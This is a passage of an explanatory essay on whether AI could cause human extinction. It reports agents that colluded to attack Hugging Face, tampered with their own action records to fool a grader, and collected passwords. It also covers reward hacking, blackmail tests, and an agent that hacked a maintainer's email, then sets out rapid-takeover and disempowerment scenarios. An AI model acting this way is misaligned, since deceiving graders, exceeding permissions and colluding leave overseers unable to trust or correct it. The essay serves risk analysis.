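Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automatic grader, not people.

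A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw what was happening and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't". Others argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 4% of the total. But most of the others never found the board. The 90% figure is therefore a better guide to what the agents tend to do, though it covers only agents that were already looking for ways to cheat.

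Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also trained models to work in teams, and it believes this led to the unauthorised cooperation.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done worse things. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The experiment by Baker and colleagues also suggests that a model's written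 reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

The incident is still a fairly clear example of an unintended goal, and agents collected access and passwords because these helped them pursue it. The optimistic case for alignment depends on models following their instructions even when breaking them would seem to help with the task, and these models did not. But the goal was mundane and close to what training rewards, and neither investigation describes a plan to rule or injure people. The incident therefore supports Dung's third premise, that some capable AI will be misaligned, much more than his fourth, that some of it will try to disempower humanity.

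### What followed, and who was at fault

Besides the pauses in training, OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed its most advanced training and introduced stricter isolation. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop and say so when a task is broken or impossible.

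OpenAI then measured how often a model would try to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. With the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100, so a model's behaviour in ordinary use can differ greatly from its tendencies under test conditions. OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although it is easier to catch something when one already knows what it looks like.

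Commentators disagreed about what had failed. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, called such incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and they argue that ordinary corporate liability would do more good. Eric Brandwine, an Amazon engineer, told SC Media that the lesson was more about "infrastructure and controls" than about models "going rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also rejects that phrase because it misleadingly compares AI agents to people.

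The critics are right to hold OpenAI responsible, because it chose to run these tests with reduced safeguards and missed warnings for weeks. But weak security explains how the agents got out, not why so many of them tried. Bengio's side doesn't deny the security failure. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs, devoted its first brief to the incident. That brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but treats the way current training can produce such goals as the more serious concern.

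### Whether current systems could escape control for good

In February 2026, five months before the attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that current AI systems lack the capabilities to bring about a loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

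Later assessments have not reversed the judgement. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that current capabilities remain insufficient, but said evidence for the component abilities was growing. It cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent support. In September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and adds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

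Whether the Hugging Face incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Singapore document counts only situations with "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the incident because OpenAI could end the runs once it knew about them. The UN panel's definition is looser and covers situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. It is hard to argue that OpenAI was reliably constraining its agents during those 11 days. The company now accepts that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

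The February judgement still looks right for a permanent loss of control, but it is quickly becoming outdated. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons grow almost sevenfold in ten months. The July agents also showed early forms of several abilities on Scribner's list, including working for days and trying to hide what they had done.

### From current models to superintelligence

All the worst results come from situations that made bad behaviour unusually likely. Lynch and colleagues left their models few good alternatives to blackmail, Vaid's agents faced a test that honest code could not pass, and OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and, in some cases, days to work on them. Multiplying these rates by the number of AI agents in the world would therefore give a far too high estimate of the danger. But OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by accident, and people will do that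 again with more powerful systems.

Good test results are also hard to generalise from. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, but a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same result. That rate would be tolerable in a programming assistant, but much less so in a system for which one failure could be irreversible. More capable models are also harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

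The most reassuring interpretation is that these are ordinary faults, which engineers find and fix as they do in other software. The fall by a factor of 100 and the differences between models support this, since a fault that one company can largely avoid is not an inevitable product of training. The history of reward hacking is less reassuring. About ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Developers have fixed many such tricks since, but OpenAI reports that the ones it finds have become more complex as models have improved. A fix can also remove only the visible part of a fault, as happened when Baker and colleagues penalised models for what they wrote.

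OpenAI's new training offers a way to test this. If the faults are ordinary, future models should stop and report impossible tasks more often as they become more capable, including in situations unlike those they trained on. If they stop only in familiar situations, or if their cheating becomes harder to see, the fixes are not keeping up. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

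The evidence is mixed on whether AIs would keep each other in check. At Hugging Face, most agents that learned of the attack joined it, and the few that objected did not stop it. Vaid's results are more encouraging. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others cheated too, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82% cheated despite being warned. Honest AIs may therefore help a good deal if they speak up early, but much less after the system has started to reward cheating.

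## How loss of control could become extinction or permanent disempowerment

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control for days, and nobody died. Critics of the extinction argument point out that an AI can be dangerous, or even unstoppable, without ending humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a small failure might grow. Communications depend on electricity, and deliveries and emergency services depend on communications, so a failure in one can spread to the others. A network outage lasts longer if it stops repair crews from contacting each other. Backup systems that look separate may fail together because they depend on the same equipment. But the failures can also stop spreading at any point, and even if they wreck the world economy, people may rebuild.

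### When a catastrophe is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for existential risk multiplies P(*C*), the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, by 1 − *Q*, and adds the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. *Q* is the chance that, if *C* happens, humanity avoids all three permanent endings: every human dies, the survivors can never restore enough of civilisation for a viable future, or humanity loses its influence over the future for good.

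Their paper gives no estimates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose P(*C*) is 10%, and a catastrophe would bring a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of permanent collapse and a 40% chance of permanent disempowerment. *Q*, the chance of avoiding all three, depends on how much they overlap. If they were independent, *Q* would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, but the same damage could cause all of them. If they never occur together, *Q* is only 10% and the first part of the sum is 9%. If every extinction also counts as a collapse, and every collapse as disempowerment, *Q* is 60% and the first part is 4%. Adding an assumed 3% for losses without a catastrophe gives a total of 12% in the first case and 7% in the second.

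*Q* can fall even as the risk of a permanent catastrophe falls. Suppose 20 of every 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 4 of those 20 catastrophes are permanent. *Q* is then 80% and the risk is 4%. If better safeguards prevent 14 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones, 4 catastrophes remain, 2 of them permanent. *Q* has dropped to 50%, but the risk has halved to 2%.

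### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published an analysis of whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. It did not cover whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

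They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable. They considered disease a plausible extinction threat, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but much stronger greenhouse gases might leave none if an AI could arrange their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

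Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is not out of the question. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

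The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't be limited to three methods. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026): chimpanzees could probably not list the ways humans might wipe them out. This is true, but nobody can check a method that hasn't been named, so the point should make people less sure of RAND's conclusion without making them sure of the opposite.

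The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone afterwards. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in order to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill the rest by any method and at any speed. RAND's obstacles would matter much less to an AI that already ruled, because no one would be left to stop its factories or shelter the survivors. The Dutch surrender did not last, because other countries freed the Netherlands five years later, but people under an AI that controlled the whole world would have no such allies.

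### Rapid takeover

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures on this danger in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the American military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if survivors could not keep their surroundings habitable.

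In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises a scenario that Christiano described a week later. It resembles the Hugging Face incident on a far larger scale. A company's AI agents, already better than people at most things, gain control of the company from inside and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the systems that run on the internet and then overthrow the government. Christiano thinks this could happen within a year, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

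Sienicki and Sienicki agree with the usual reply that people could often switch the machines off, but say this works only when people notice the danger in time, can reach the computers involved, and won't do more harm by stopping them. If copies had spread over millions of machines, it would be hard to reach them all, and if hospitals and power companies relied on the same systems, switching everything off could kill people.

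The step from controlling computers to using physical force is harder to believe. An AI could steal money and hire people without a body, but soldiers can refuse orders, and someone has to repair the power lines. Until robots can do that work, an AI that killed most people would probably destroy itself too. Butler gave this reason for thinking that machines would treat humans well, but it would no longer hold once machines could build and maintain themselves.

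### Why an AI in control might kill people, or spare them

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25% and the expected death toll would be about half of all living people.

The most important reason is indifference combined with a need for resources. An AI that did not care about people might expand its industry until the oceans boiled, or take the land and energy people need to live. Greenblatt gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction. An AI might also kill people because they threaten its hold on power, or because killing them makes the takeover easier. He puts the chance of extinction for these reasons at about 5%, if industrial expansion has not already caused it. He attributes the remaining 4% or so to AIs that want to kill people, or to change them so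 much that it amounts to killing them.

The main reason Greenblatt doesn't think extinction more likely is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guesses that keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually collect from space, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough. He thinks it 85% likely that an AI would have some such concern, and 80% likely that this would then be enough to stop industry from killing everyone. Multiplying the two gives about a 70% chance that people would be spared in this way. A stronger concern, which he also thinks possible, would raise the chance of survival further.

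A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cares slightly about people might still do nothing to spare them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise care a little about people but prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting for them. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a little for people's survival, just as most humans would refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for another galaxy. The disagreement is therefore about what kind of concern training produces, and the polite behavior of current models is weak evidence about that.

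In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on outcomes where AI kills many people but not nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to remove them altogether. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

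From this Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He seems to count as takeovers only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. If deaths in the middle group average 50%, the overall average is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. But an AI might take over without killing many people, and including such cases would lower the average. His argument is strongest against the idea that an AI would kill billions and then tolerate the survivors.

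Competition between AIs could make a takeover less likely but deadlier. Rival AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over. But if they took over together and then competed to expand, each might be unable to delay long enough to keep people alive without falling behind. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death.

Estimates like Greenblatt's explain how someone can be very worried about losing control but much less worried about extinction. A person who puts takeover at 20% and accepts his 25% chance of extinction given a takeover should put extinction by this route at 5%. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at kinds of events that an AI takeover might resemble. In what he calls a rough exercise, he also found that the expected degree of AI control over the world far exceeded the odds of extinction.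 People who survived such a takeover would not be in charge, but they might live quite comfortably or in a shelter on a ruined planet.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without a takeover or a single moment of defeat, and even without any AI seeking power. They reason that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, think and take part, and that this need would disappear if AI did these things better and more cheaply. Kaczynski imagined something similar, but Kulveit and colleagues explain in much more detail how it could happen.

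Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work about 60%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI replaces that work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to serve the people who earned them. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't, so even owners who dislike the change have to go along with it.

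Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford what they need. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on food. Its income doubles, but the price of food rises eightfold because AI companies are bidding for the same land and energy, so the same food now costs 120% of its income. A gradual process could end in extinction this way, much as Moravec imagined.

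Culture is protected in a different way, because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out with them. AI that writes, recommends and eventually consumes most stories, news and songs could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small precedent from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then bring it out in models from other companies. It did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

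Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so such money doesn't have to corrupt a state that already has strong institutions. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run it, whereas a government with AI officials, AI police and laws too complicated for anyone to follow without AI might need its citizens for very little.

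Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence elections and public opinion. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent any of this, because it could all happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

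*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, financial crises or voters might well interrupt it over several decades. An interruption would give people more time, but it would not by itself restore the skills and institutions they had already lost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that most people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If so, the early stages might look like ordinary inequality, with some people gaining influence while most lose it, and the winners would have little reason to stop the process.

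Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that the pressures exist, but less convincingly that people could never resist them. Democracies have banned child labour and limited working hours, even though companies could profit from employing children and from longer hours. But those reforms came about partly because workers could strike, which would achieve nothing if employers no longer needed them.

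### People who use AI to kill or to rule

Someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to cause mass death. Russell thinks that over the next year or two, human misuse poses a higher risk than AI acting on its own. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that some safety tests create a false sense of security because they rely too much on the assumption that attackers would lack practical know-how.

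Misuse removes one obstacle on Vermeer's list, since the AI doesn't need to choose extinction as its objective. The others remain, and few attackers want everyone dead, because most want land, revenge, money or obedience, which require survivors. Misuse is therefore much more likely to cause a disaster than extinction, unless the disaster also destroys people's ability to recover.

People could also use AI to stay in power permanently. A dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and the government fell within days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces could remove this check, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they begin. Better alignment would not prevent this and might make it worse, because the ruler would want machines that never disobey.

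Whether such a regime would count as permanent human disempowerment depends partly on the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how influence has to be shared among people, and under a dictator a few humans would still have plenty. For everyone else, the difference between an AI ruler and a human ruler with an AI army might be small. Dictatorships have usually been temporary because dictators die and their followers quarrel. AI could enforce a dead ruler's orders or keep the followers from splitting, though no regime is known to have tried either.

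### What makes disempowerment permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A legal right to switch a system off does not count as a realistic way if using it would leave a country without food or electricity.

After a rapid takeover, the AI would have reasons to stop people from regaining control, whereas in a gradual process people might lose the ability to regain it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it weakens its capacity to use that judgement later. People can still vote, but they eventually lack the expertise and standing to challenge the machines' decisions.

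In a simple model, whether people lose control permanently depends on whether their chance of regaining it falls over time. Suppose that chance is 5% in the first decade. If it stays at 5% per decade, there is only about an 8% chance that they will still be without control after 500 years, and they will almost certainly regain it eventually. If it halves every decade, because people forget more and the machines become more capable, there is about a 90% chance that they will never regain it.

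Preserving the chance of regaining control could therefore matter as much as preventing the loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent backup systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and tested procedures. A power company could, for example, run its grid without AI for one day a month to check that it still can, because a written procedure that has never been tried may fail when it is needed.

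## Who has warned of extinction, and how far their word counts

Few people can check every step of this argument, so most have to decide whom to trust. Since 2023 some of the best-known people in computer science have warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, while others with equally good credentials think this is nonsense.

### Two public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this fear and to show them how many others shared it.

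The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or specific policy proposal. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who did sign, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. The signatures are good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but very little evidence of how likely they think it is.

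In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, went much further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers, along with a retired American admiral, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people signed, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Most of them know no more about AI than the average voter, so their number matters more to politicians than to anyone estimating the risk.

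Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". But a rule that stops development until scientists agree is still a ban until they do. Hardin's list of notable signers includes none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023. Unlike the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing, this proposal would have stopped work that their companies were spending billions on.

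### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

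Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such pressure to compete, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would.

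The next day Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Some outlets wrongly called Hubinger a former employee, but he still led alignment science at Anthropic, which made his reply more remarkable than the resignation. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

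Hubinger's figure is higher than it may sound because it is for extinction, not just an AI takeover. Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If that is right and extinction would come only through a takeover, Hubinger's figure implies a more than 40% chance of a takeover within the decade.

Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that "most people could die" if that happened, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the whole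 warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's post. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more people hear it. True beliefs can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he wrote.

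### The Hinton Lectures

Two months later Hinton and Christiano spoke in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series. Hinton admitted that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He also observed that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This point is weaker than it seems, because no animal has ever designed and trained a more intelligent one, so there are also few natural examples of an attempt at such control failing.

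Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano saw a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years and meaningful risks within six to twelve months. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

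In another lecture, Christiano applied the same idea to governments. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thinks a rogue AI could recruit human allies, whereas people often assume that everyone would unite against it. He thinks it could also leave the public unsure whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or technology company abusing AI.

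The following week he said in an interview that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance over three years would be about 27%, so "high risk" here need not mean that a takeover is more likely than not. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he admitted that few people share this view.

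### The dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. In October he said he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks the agents did exactly what people asked, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes, but nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

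LeCun also makes a technical argument. In January he said at Davos that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed, according to Fortune (2026). Since then, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. That makes "never" a much bolder prediction, though humanlike intelligence requires many abilities besides mathematics. Even if he is right, his objection applies to only one method. His own company, AMI Labs, is trying another, and if it succeeds, somebody will have to align the resulting system.

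Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, responded to the September posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He points out that millions of programmers use AI agents without trouble, and that OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents. Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few safeguards and days to work without supervision. He doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, but thinks they could do great harm. His solution is to stop making this kind of agent more powerful.

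This is a good description of what went wrong at OpenAI. Newport is less convincing when he adds that companies could give up such agents and lose almost no revenue. An agent that can work for days without supervision is worth a lot to customers who have no interest in hacking. Vaid's agents also cheated, though far less seriously, on plain programming problems without any hacking tools. On policy, Newport is closer to Coxon than his title suggests, since both think the companies are behaving recklessly and should not be left to decide this for themselves.

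The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, defends Coxon's honesty. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at AI companies believe, but sees less reason to think they understand how the world works outside their field. He has never seen anyone in their circle give a sophisticated account of how a superintelligence would go from wanting to take over to killing every human. Greenblatt has attempted one, but concluded that extinction was the less likely outcome of a takeover.

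### Whether the warnings are marketing

When Hubinger posted his reply, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Many people suspected that the warning was advertising, and AI powerful enough to end the world does sound capable of ordinary work such as accounting. Richard Seymour makes this charge most strongly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio makes a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

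The share sale fits this theory fairly well. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity", but investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports. The company raised $81.3 billion, and the share price rose 17% on the first day. The warnings did not ruin the sale, though this doesn't mean they helped it. The prospectus's wording is also poor evidence of a sales pitch, because American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong.

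People with business experience disagreed about whether fear would help sales. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the warning could ruin the sale (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). LeCun, a critic of Anthropic, called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had left two months before any of his shares vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too. Hubinger's post is even harder to explain as marketing. Fear helps a company sell protection, but Hubinger wrote that his employer did not yet have any.

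The charge also doesn't explain the whole history of the idea. Turing and Good had nothing to sell, and Hinton left Google before he began to speak openly. Even where the charge is right about a speaker's motives, the speaker may still be right about the danger, though the evidence is a better guide to that than the speaker's word.

### What the experts are experts in

The argument that AI could cause human extinction draws on several fields. Coxon's work on pretraining gave him a good view of how fast models are improving, but taught him little about whether a disease could reach every island. The same is true of the Turing Award winners on both sides. RAND's researchers had more relevant expertise on that question because they studied the physical means of killing everyone. They found that this would be very hard to do, but could not rule it out.

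Hubinger and Christiano know about as much about alignment as anyone. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan deserves more trust than his 10% estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade. He runs the team that would have to carry out such a plan, so he would know if there were one, but nobody has a method for measuring the chance of extinction.

Experts tend to judge well when they make many similar predictions and soon find out which were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody can practise predicting extinction in this way. AI researchers have had some practice at predicting progress, but they have done it poorly. According to Capacity, LeCun told Axios, when speaking about forecasts of job losses, that the field has a long history of being too optimistic about how soon machines will overtake people. Good made that mistake, but Cotra recently erred by expecting progress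 to be slower than it was.

Security specialists often deal with software that does things its owners didn't want. Those who spoke to Hall (2026) for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. This is sensible advice about present systems, but it doesn't settle what would happen with an AI that was better at security than the specialists.

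### Whether their judgements are independent

Agreement among experts is much better evidence when they reached their conclusion separately than when they learned it from each other. Suppose someone starts with a 1% belief that the danger is real, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Five independent warnings would raise that belief to about 24%. If four of the five simply repeated the first, it should rise only to about 2%.

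The September warnings were far from independent. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton had all worked at Anthropic. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and co-written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so finding worried people there isn't surprising. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that those who worried most joined first.

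Hinton's warning is better evidence. He had spent his career building neural networks, believing they would be good for people, and he has little to gain from concluding the opposite. Christiano had worried about AI for years, but he wrote that recent progress had made him see a meaningful risk in the very near term. Colleagues have less influence on changes of mind like these, though the same few events may have moved both men.

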